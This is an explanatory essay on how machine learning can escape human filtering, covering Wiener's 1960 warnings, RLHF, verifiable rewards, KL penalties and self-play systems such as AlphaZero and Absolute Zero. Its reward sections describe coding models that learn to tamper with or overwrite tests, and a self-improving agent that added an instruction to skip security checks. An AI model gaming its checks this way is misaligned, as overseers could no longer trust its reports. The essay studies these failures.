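# Learning without human filters: what happens when machines learn beyond human oversight and values

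## What is the worry about machines that learn without human filters?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data or to its own results, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote out in full. Nearly all of today's well-known AI systems, including chatbots, use machine learning. Since at least 1960, some scientists have worried about what will happen once people stop guiding it in detail. The worry is usually that machines will teach themselves at a speed nobody can match, without anyone deciding what they learn.

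The worry combines three separate claims. The first is that machines learn by themselves, without a person supplying examples or corrections. The second is that they learn faster than people can follow. The third is that no human judgement sorts what they learn, so they learn bad lessons along with good ones. Here, "human filter" means any point in training or use at which human judgement decides what a system may learn, keep or do. The field has no established term for this.

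Each claim can hold while the other two fail, so it is easy to prove one and mistakenly think you have proved all three. A checkers program that practises against itself overnight on one slow computer learns by itself, but if it prints out its settings, its programmer can read them the next morning and discard any change he dislikes. A spam filter that trains on ten million messages in an hour learns faster than anyone could read them, but if a person labelled every message, everything it learned came from a person. A program that learns from unsorted old letters, a few pages a day, is neither self-taught nor fast, but nobody has judged what goes into it.

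### Wiener's article of 1960

The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener was the first to state the worry in full. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on what automation might do to the people who used it, and *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

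Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that people can therefore step in whenever they like. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand anything a machine does, but he worried that they might understand it too late to step in.

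Wiener's evidence came from checkers. The simplest game-playing machine assigns fixed numerical weights to things like pieces gained or freedom of movement, adds them up, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine periodically reviews past games and works out which weights would have best fitted the won games. It then plays with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them, and he concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control over them.

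Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) gave a slightly lower figure of 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. The level of play matters more than this small difference, because what had escaped control in 1959 was only a program that played decent checkers. Fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and a little later, after one series of 28 practice games, observers rated it a better-than-average player.

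Wiener next argued that when a machine programs itself by learning, however good it is, its designer loses an effective understanding of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions. The designer still knows the procedure for changing the weights, but not necessarily why the machine ended up with these weights or what a particular move is for. This matters because anyone who wants to prevent an unwelcome result has to foresee it while the machine is still running.

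Another worry is that machines may act so fast that people's criticism of what they do comes long after it could be useful. Wiener compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can react to what he senses and brake.

Wiener's last step concerns the machine's goal. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably destroy humanity first, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. The machine would have to learn from a war game, which needs rules for who wins. If those rules differ from what the country wants, a machine that works correctly may still find a policy that secures "a nominal victory on points" but loses everything the rules left out, including national survival.

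Wiener argued that an operator who can switch a machine off may still not know when to do so. He compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because his body sends back no signals about its position. Wiener's other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

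The bottle factory does not learn, and six months is slow enough that a walk through the warehouse would have saved the owner. This part of the argument therefore requires neither self-teaching nor superhuman speed, only a person who has stopped looking, which makes it harder to dismiss than the rest. It is also more hopeful, since people can decide to look. Wiener seems to have seen it this way too, describing the danger in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* as "essentially intellectual laziness".

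His argument about speed is less well supported. Most of the examples concern machines that *act* too fast for anyone to intervene, but a machine can act fast on something it learned slowly and under close supervision. The claim that machines learn too fast to check needs separate evidence.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

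Samuel disagreed in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. His checkers program largely supports this. It could choose 16 features of a board position at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had drawn up, and set their weights, but it could not invent new features. Samuel also fixed a separate term for the advantage in pieces, which the program could not alter, because that term determined which direction counted as improvement. He noted that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose his pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them.

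A footnote in Samuel's paper gives a more telling example. His learning procedure adjusted the score of the current position towards the score found by looking several moves ahead. He reasoned that a closer match meant better play. But the program could match the scores perfectly by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, without learning anything about checkers. Only the piece count, which Samuel had forced into the score, prevented this.

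So Samuel was right that the machine's purpose came from people. Wiener had not denied this, but he feared that people would put in the wrong purpose. In Samuel's checkers program, a single plus sign separated playing to win from playing to lose. Samuel had good reason to be calm about such a mistake, because he would have seen it himself in the first game, on one board. In later comments on Wiener's work, he still wrote of the mathematician's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

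### How a machine learns

A learning system needs adjustable numbers (called weights), a measure of success, and a procedure that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in whatever direction improves the measure. In Samuel's program, the weights determined how much each of the 16 features counted. After a move, the program compared its earlier score for the position with a new score computed by looking ahead. If the earlier score had been too low, the program raised the weights of features that had counted in the position's favor and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it.

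Today's systems do the same thing on another scale, and without the list of features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual design, a neural network: layers of simple processing units, in which each connection between units has a strength, and these strengths are the weights. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts them. In the standard method the algorithm works out, for each weight *w*, how much the error *L* would rise if *w* rose slightly, and then moves *w* a small step the other way:

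*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Nobody specifies which features the network should detect. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, because detecting these features reduces the error.

Samuel could print his program's weights and read them. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available language model from Meta, has about 405 billion weights. Researchers can print those too, but readers couldn't understand the model from the printout. The loss of understanding that Wiener described is much greater here than in the machines he knew.

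### One question through three kinds of training

Developers build a modern language model in stages, and human judgement enters each stage differently. Suppose a pancake recipe for four people uses 300 grams of flour, and someone asks a model how much six people need. The answer is 450 grams.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text. Suppose one web page has the pancake question followed by "450". If the model gave "450" a probability of 10 per cent, its error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3; at 90 per cent the error falls to about 0.1. Training reduces the error by adjusting the weights to make "450" more probable. The error measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is right, so training on another page that says 400 grams makes "400" more probable.

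A model that has been through only this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. It may well respond to the pancake problem by adding a second problem about waffles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law, and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

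Much of what happens in those later stages is *reinforcement learning* (RL), which is learning by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a number, the *reward*, that measures how well it did. Training then makes the actions that received more reward more likely. It does this by changing the *policy*, the learned rule by which the system chooses its next output or action. Samuel's program had a policy for choosing moves. A language model's policy is the model itself, which takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The two main kinds of RL for language models differ in where the reward comes from.

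In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), it comes from people, at one remove. As Lambert lays out the process, developers first train the model to follow questions at all, usually on worked examples. Next they collect preferences. A rater sees two answers to the pancake question, one a bare "450" and the other explaining that 300 grams for four is 75 grams each, and that six times 75 is 450. The rater picks the explanation. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r*, usually on the assumption that

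P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If A leads by 2 points, they should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and RL makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the method as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

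Humans do filter what the model learns here, but indirectly. People judge a sample of answers, and a reward model extrapolates from those judgments to score far more answers that no one reads. Lambert calls the resulting reward at best a proxy for what people want, and warns that training can optimize for it too heavily. Developers commonly add a *KL penalty*, a term that lowers the reward as the model being trained drifts from its starting version. The penalty limits how much a mistake in the reward can change the model, but it doesn't correct the mistake. If hurried raters like a warm, confident answer that says 400 grams, the reward model will learn to score it highly.

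*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the rater with a short program. The model attempts the pancake question many times, and the program compares the final number in each attempt with 450. A match might earn a reward of 1 and anything else 0. Attempts that end in 450 become more likely, and so does the working that led to them. Because the reward depends only on the final number, it is the same whether that working is tidy, roundabout, or contains two errors that happen to cancel.

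Lambert lists RLVR as the newest of the main training methods used after pretraining. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with presenting it as a way to build "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. He repeats DeepSeek's estimate that turning its V3 model into R1 cost only another $294,000. Other laboratories followed quickly. In passages quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RLVR as the major new stage of 2025. Models trained this way began, without instruction, to split problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches. Karpathy added that RLVR gave so much capability for the money that it used computing power meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size while their RL runs grew much longer.

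Of the three methods, RLVR comes closest to a machine learning by itself, but it still depends on people. They chose the pancake question, decided that 450 was the right answer and wrote the program that checks for it, much as Samuel fixed the piece count and let his program find the rest. They no longer read the answers as they come in, so if the answer key listed 400 by mistake, training would push the model towards 400 and no rater would be there to object.

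## Where can human judgement filter what a machine learns?

"Without filters" is clear only when the speaker says which filter is missing. Developers can apply human judgement at six points: which data enter training, which tasks the system practises on, what is rewarded, how closely training keeps the policy to a model of human text, which updates are kept after testing, and which actions the finished system may take. Few systems have a person deciding at all six points, and the effect of removing people depends greatly on which points they controlled.

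### Data and tasks

Pretraining uses far too much text for people to read it all, so they write rules to filter it. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional method, in which scripts go through a copy of a large part of the web and remove duplicates, pages from unwanted addresses, pages with profanity, and pages with too few sentences. In newer pipelines, a model does much of the choosing. For the FineWeb-Edu collection, a Llama model rated pages for educational value, and the developers used those ratings to train a classifier that scored the rest. A later system, Craw4LLM, uses a model's scores earlier in the process, to choose which links to follow.

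If developers dropped the rules and the classifiers altogether, a model would learn to predict spam and abuse just as it learns to predict anything else, since the training error measures only prediction. Letting a classifier choose the pages is a much smaller change. People still chose educational value as the criterion, but they no longer see the pages that the classifier misjudges.

Models increasingly write the training tasks too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 tasks on which developers trained the model as an agent, a system that uses tools such as web search to complete tasks. Models wrote the prompts for nearly two thirds of them. For 4,417 tasks, an agent also built the whole setting. Given a category such as travel planning, it gathered data from the internet and wrote tools for looking things up. It then wrote a simple task, a solution and a program to check solutions,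 and made the task harder round by round. One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou on which no hotel or restaurant repeats and the meal budget depends on the price of the second night's hotel. The developers kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

People designed this procedure, but nobody had to judge whether any individual task taught a worthwhile skill. The procedure kept a task if a program could check it and the model could sometimes do it. Practice chosen this way will favour tasks that are easy to check, such as booking travel, over tasks that are harder to check, such as breaking bad news to a patient.

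### Reward

RL needs a reward to increase, so developers cannot remove the reward; they can only change who or what decides it. For reasoning and agent tasks, fixed rules determined DeepSeek-V3.2's reward, for example by checking whether the final answer was correct. For more general requests, a model scored the answers against criteria specific to each prompt.

Its successor went further and dropped the usual separate reward model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model in training also acts as the judge, and RL improves both its judging and its answering. People still guide the criteria and supply some ratings, though far fewer than before. The company describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but that is its own assessment, and a judge that shares its weights with the model it judges could plausibly share its blind spots.

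Taking people out of the reward does not by itself make the reward worse. A program that compares an answer with a fixed value such as 450 isn't affected by fatigue or a warm tone. But only a rater who reads the answer can notice a problem that the scoring rule left out.

### The hold of human text

The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting version, and so near the human text from which that version learned. Call the starting version π₀, the reference model. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy in training gives to an output *y*, and let *r*(y) be the reward for that output. Training then tries to maximize

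E[*r*] − β · KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

E[*r*] is the average reward. The KL term is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows when π gives high probability to outputs that were very unlikely under π₀. The number β is the price of drifting. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(*r*(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this solution is optimal. The objective equals β · ln Z minus β times the KL distance from π to the solution. That distance is never negative and is zero only when π is the solution, so no other policy can do better.

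Training multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Halving β squares this factor, so modest changes in β can have very large effects.

In an invented example, a coding model has to repair a faulty program, and its reward is the share of tests that pass. Some of the tests are out of date, so a real fix earns only 0.6. A partial fix earns 0.3, and tampering with the tests so that they all pass earns 1.0. The reference model almost never tampers.

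| Output | Probability at the start | Flawed reward | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 70% | 0.6 | 90.4% | 19.0% |
| Partial fix | 29.9% | 0.3 | 8.6% | 0.02% |
| Tampering | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 81.0% |

With β = 0.2, the real fix has a weight of 0.70 × e³, or 14.06. The partial fix has 0.299 × e^1.5, or 1.34, and tampering has 0.001 × e⁵, or 0.15. Tampering's share of the total weight is therefore 0.15 out of 15.55, about 1 per cent. With β = 0.05, the exponents become 12, 6 and 20, the weights are roughly 113,900, 121 and 485,200, and tampering's share rises to 81 per cent.

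The figures in between are more worrying, I'd think, to anyone who has to choose β by trial.

At β = 0.1, tampering is only 7 per cent and real fixes are 91 per cent, slightly better than at 0.2, so a developer would have good reason to loosen the penalty further. Once β falls below about 0.06, tampering becomes more common than the real fix. The developer could not detect this from the average reward, which rises from 0.51 at the start to 0.92 at β = 0.05 while the share of real fixes falls from 70 per cent to 19.

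Weakening the penalty helps when the reward is sound. If the real fix earned 1.0, the partial fix 0.3 and tampering 0, the model would choose the real fix 98.7 per cent of the time at β = 0.2 and almost 100 per cent of the time at β = 0.05. The right penalty strength therefore depends on how much the developers trust their reward, and developers with a reliable answer key for mathematics can sensibly choose a weak penalty.

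The penalty also keeps the model close to what people write, which is not the same as what they approve of. The reference model already tampered 0.1 per cent of the time before RL began. If it had tampered 30 per cent of the time, the penalty would have helped to preserve that. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that the formula also leaves the odds between two outputs with equal reward the same as in the reference model. If a pass-or-fail check accepted both the real fix and the tampering, the odds between them would remain 700 to 1 for any β above zero. The invented example goes wrong because it rewards tampering more than the real fix.

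Actual training does not follow the formula so neatly. Li and colleagues trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each. Before RL, about 13 per cent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, RL cut this to 2.5 per cent. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the figure after RL was 16 per cent on average, which was too uncertain to count as a rise. With training steps three times as large, however, it rose by 60 percentage points. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so when the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on the others, and when the checker rejects it, less likely. The experiment is tiny, but it suggests that developers should worry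 most about cheats that work everywhere, such as tampering with tests.

Larger models do learn to cheat by overwriting the function that tests their work. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming problems, and it learned this cheat within about 100 training steps in every observed run.

### How far developers have loosened it

According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), researchers proposed the penalty for this kind of training in 2017, to keep a model from losing what it had learned in pretraining. It later also became the usual defence against flawed rewards.

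Developers of several recent reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. The Allen Institute for AI removed it when training Olmo 3, its family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this common practice and reports that it let the model change more freely without destabilising training or over-optimising the reward. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in mathematics. DAPO, a widely used training method, has no KL term, which *FG-ExPO* (2026) describes as trading stability for exploration.

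Developers sometimes drop the KL penalty because it requires keeping a copy of the reference model in memory throughout training. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a reasoning model for science and mathematics, dropped the reference model because it would not fit on their two graphics processors alongside the model being trained.

These are all models whose developers publish their methods, and the leading closed models may differ. Setting β = 0 also doesn't immediately remove the influence of human text, because the model still starts from a pretrained model, usually one that has had further training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes that the Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on worked examples and on preferences between answers before RLVR began. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also proves that this kind of RL keeps each update close to the current policy even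 without a penalty. That is a weaker guarantee, because each update is measured from the current model rather than the original one, so many small updates can add up to a large change. However, the same paper cites work arguing that the final model also stays fairly close to the original.

A KL penalty doesn't always keep a model close to human text, either. In experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the models learned from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to recent versions of themselves. Removing it made a standard method collapse when rewards were rare. The final stage of DeepSeek-V4's training minimizes the KL distance to more than ten specialist models, which had themselves been trained with RL. Both uses may make training steadier, but neither pulls the model directly back towards human writing.

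Developers who drop the KL penalty have other defences. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) steered training towards solutions that small changes in the weights barely affect, because reward models were more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in its experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applied the penalty only to the model's predictions on the text of the task, not to its answers. Cheating stayed under 3 per cent on three tasks where ordinary training had produced rates of up to 100 per cent. An outsider can therefore conclude fairly little from a missing KL penalty without knowing how good the reward is and what else the developers did.

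### Testing and permissions

RL changes a model's weights many thousands of times, and nobody approves each change. Developers save copies along the way, test some of them and decide which to keep. If they test only the last copy, they may miss behavior that appeared early in training and faded later.

Systems that modify themselves can also decide which changes to adopt. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into finding a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating the proposal and putting it into effect. A person may approve the change, but the process can run without one. The survey recounts an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent was improving another, and some of the practice tasks involved websites with improvised security certificates. The improving agent added a standing instruction to skip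 the check that a connection really leads to the intended site. The instruction was one line of text, and a human reviewer who read it could have stopped the change. Later versions inherited it and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

Permissions, the last filter, determine which files a system may change, which websites it may visit and when it has to ask for approval. The developer and the organization that deploys the system usually share these decisions, but anyone who downloads the weights of DeepSeek's V4 gets them under the permissive MIT licence and largely sets the limits alone. DeepSeek applies its terms of service to people who use V4 through the company's own servers.

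Limits on actions do not alter what a model has learned. Suppose a company deploys the coding model trained with β = 0.05 and makes the test files read-only. The model can no longer change the tests, but its weights are the same, and it still tries to tamper 81 per cent of the time. If a customer runs it without the lock, the tampering resumes at once. The same lock during training would have had a much larger effect, because tampering would have failed, earned no reward and so never become common. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found something similar. Suppressing cheating only while a model generated its answers worked less well than building a penalty into the training signal, because training could still change the weights in ways that got around the suppression.

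An agent that learns while it works is a partial exception. It may record in its memory that an action was refused and stop trying it, or it may record a workaround.

### Five kinds of system

The table shows who or what decides at each point. It describes typical designs, and real products often combine several of them.

| System | Data | Tasks | Reward | Hold of human text | Updates kept | Actions in use |
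|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-game program trained by self-play | Its own games | People choose the game | The rules of the game | None | Match results; developers choose the final version | Legal moves only |
| RLHF chatbot | Rules and classifiers; people supply examples | Mostly people | A model of human ratings | KL penalty | Developers, after tests | Developer and deployer |
| RLVR reasoning model | As for the chatbot, plus its own attempts | People and, increasingly, models | Answer keys and test programs | Pretrained start; weak penalty or none | Developers, after tests | Developer and deployer |
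| Model that sets its own tasks | Pretraining text, then its own problems | The model, within types that people fixed | A program that runs code, under a rule that people wrote | Pretrained start; penalty optional | Developers, after tests | Developer and deployer |
| Agent that writes its own memory | Whatever it meets at work | Users | Often no number; the agent or a checker judges success | Fixed weights, but no penalty on what it writes down | The agent or an automatic test; human approval optional | Permissions from user or deployer |

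Each of the five has at least one of the six filters. The board-game program learns with the least human material, since it needs neither human games nor human text. But people chose the game, its rules measure success perfectly, and the worst possible outcome is a lost game. The model that sets its own tasks is less independent than it sounds. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Absolute Zero* that they trained such a model without external data, but they picked the three kinds of programming task, wrote the reward rule and started from models that had already learned from human text.

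By contrast, the agent with a memory may be built on a model that has passed every filter a careful developer can apply, but it then collects notes that no developer will see. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless accumulated experience can weaken a system's safe behavior. This makes the agent the most worrying case in the table, even though its weights never change.

A system built with every human filter in place might also lose them later. Pu and colleagues use the term recursive self-improvement only for systems that can revise the mechanism governing their later updates. Such a system could become able to edit the approval step, the tests and the criteria for success. They find that researchers have so far measured these systems' gains in capability more directly than whether the original limits survive.

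### Unjudged and harmful are different things

Whether a person judged what a system learned is a fact about how it learned, and doesn't settle whether what it learned conflicts with human values. People who worry about unfiltered learning often assume a conflict from the lack of judgement without noticing. A chess program may find an opening that no human has ever considered, and nobody is worse off. Human judgement can also cause the problem, as when the hurried raters who liked the 400-gram pancake answer made the chatbot worse.

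*Absolute Zero* reports that when Zhao and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, it occasionally produced chains of reasoning that they found concerning. They called this the "uh-oh moment". No person had judged this reasoning, and it may well conflict with human values. But before Llama began setting its own tasks, it had been trained on an enormous amount of human text, which also contains concerning things. Occasional examples can't show whether the self-training produced such reasoning or merely brought it out. To find out, researchers would at least need to check how often the same model produced it before the self-training.

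## How can a machine learn without human examples?

Developers have gradually removed human input from training. In some systems they dropped the examples of good play, in others the worked solutions, and eventually the human-written practice problems too. Each time, they needed another way to tell good attempts from bad ones. The best-known successes are in board games, mathematics and programming, where a computer can apply the rules exactly and check millions of attempts.

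### Go from the rules alone

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more of it than the other. AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then practised against itself.

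In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games, as described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, so its first games were random. It learned by *self-play*, training in which a system produces its own opponents or problems.

The network takes a board position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. An estimate like *v*, which predicts how much reward a situation will bring, is called a *value function*.

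Before each move, the program also searches ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has rarely tried. Let *s* be the share of simulations that went through each move, and let *z* be the result of the finished game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces the error

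(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *s* · ln *p*

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, but the search uses 25, 62.5 and 12.5 per cent of its simulations on them. The second part of the error is 1.13, and it would fall to 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the search's percentages. If the network estimates *v* at 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first part is 0.64. An estimate of 0.6 would have made it 0.16. After training, the network favours the second move from the start, so the next search begins with a better guess and can improve on it further.

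A program that trains on its own predictions could easily fail to improve. AlphaGo Zero had two protections against this. The rules of Go determined who won, whatever the network had predicted, and the network played far better with search than without it. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games, the final network scored 3,055 without search, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and 5,185 with search. In effect, search always gave the network a much stronger player to learn from, so no outside player was needed.

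After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but also used human games and hand-chosen features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

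They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that imitation alone can hold a program back.

AlphaGo Zero learned some of the same things that human players do. After three hours it chased captures greedily, as beginners do. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and at 47 hours it played one of these most often. Later it played a previously unknown variation more often. But it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn about the game. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as free of the limits of human knowledge, which seems fair for Go, although people chose the design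 of its network and its search.

### The same method in chess and shogi

Go suits this kind of network unusually well because its rules are the same all over the board and every game in these experiments ended in a win or a loss. Chess suits it less well because pawns move only forward, castling differs between the two sides of the board, and many games are drawn. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested whether the method would also work for chess. Their program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost the same settings for each.

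AlphaZero left out several things that people had built into AlphaGo Zero. The earlier program used rotated and mirrored copies of each Go position, because people knew that these were equivalent, and its developers had specially tuned its search. It also adopted a new version of itself only if that version won at least 55 per cent of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero dropped this test, which was an automatic filter rather than a human one, and used each update in the next games straight away. It evidently did not need the test, since it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

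| Game | Opponent | Training time to overtake a leading program | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | Under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 8 hours, to overtake the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Much like Samuel's checkers program, Stockfish judged positions by adding up weighted features that people had chosen. It examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000 but used its network to choose them far more selectively. During training, AlphaZero independently discovered the 12 openings that people play most often.

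The four-hour figure reflects DeepMind's hardware as well as the method. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many.

AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. Silver and colleagues used the same general method for every game, but they trained a separate copy for each one. The textbook chapter *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

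### Proofs and answers without worked solutions

Mathematics has something like the rules of a game, because mathematicians can write a *formal proof* in a language so strict that a program can check every step. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system from 2024, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. According to Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, it then produced about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. They call it the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver worked on AlphaProof, so this is an insider's account.

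The first 100,000 proofs, which came from humans, made up only about 0.1 per cent of AlphaProof's total, but they may have mattered much more than that share suggests. A system that cannot yet prove anything earns no reward and has nothing to build on, whereas a random Go player wins some of its games against another random player.

This problem is worse for language models. A network with random weights produces gibberish, and could do so for a very long time before it happened to produce the answer to a word problem. So developers keep pretraining and remove human input only from the later stages. In 2025, DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to a *base model*, one that has only been pretrained. Zhao and colleagues explain that this "zero" setting uses no worked solutions from people or other models.

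Other developers have since used the recipe on smaller models, and Zhao and colleagues compare several of them. One is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. After pretraining, it averaged 27.5 per cent on six mathematics tests. RLVR on 8,500 problems raised this to 38.5 per cent, and another team reached 41.6 per cent with 57,000 problems. These gains are large given that RL included no worked solutions, but people had still collected the problems and answers, and pretraining had very probably included plenty of worked mathematics.

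When the reward depends only on the answer, nothing requires the reasoning to be readable. R1-Zero began mixing languages in its reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues show a similar case from their own model. The model was explaining in English how a program finds pairs of numbers, switched to Chinese in brackets to say that the program avoids repeated and reversed pairs, and then returned to English. The remark was sensible and the answer was right. Checking only the answer does not discourage such switches, but someone who reads only English would have to translate part of the reasoning to follow it.

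### A model that sets its own problems

The zero setting still needs people to supply problems with known answers. In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed that need with a system called the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a single language model proposes programming problems, tries to solve them, and is trained to improve at both.

Every problem has three parts: a short program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees some of them and has to work out the rest. One program in the paper sorts a list of numbers, multiplies the first by the length of the list, the second by one less, and so on, and adds up the results. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it gives 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20. This can become three kinds of problem:

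- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input, and has to predict 20.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the number 20, and has to find an input that produces it. The list 4, 3, 2, 1 would do just as well, since the program sorts it first.
- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. The checker tests its answer on further examples that it has not seen.

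A *code executor*, software that runs programs, works out the answers, so no human has to write them. It also rejects any proposed program that produces an error, gives different outputs when run twice, or uses certain software packages that could damage the system. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input. The proposer was then shown samples of its own earlier problems and had to produce something different.

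The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. Wrong answers and badly formatted ones cost it points. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If *m* is the solver's average success rate on a problem, the proposer earns

0 if *m* = 0 or *m* = 1, and otherwise 1 − *m*

Suppose the solver tries each problem eight times. If it never succeeds, the proposer earns 0, because the problem may be hopeless. If it succeeds twice, *m* is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. If it succeeds all eight times, the proposer earns 0 again, because the problem was too easy.

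The highest possible reward, 0.875, goes to a problem that the solver gets right exactly once. But the proposer can't reliably aim for that, because the solver will often fail such a hard problem on every try. If the solver's chance of success on each try is *q*, the proposer's average reward is (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸. This is highest, at 0.65, when *q* is about 26 per cent. It falls to about 0.50 when *q* is 50 per cent and 0.29 when *q* is 5 per cent. The rule therefore pushes the proposer towards problems that the solver gets right roughly one time in four, and those problems have to get harder as the solver improves.

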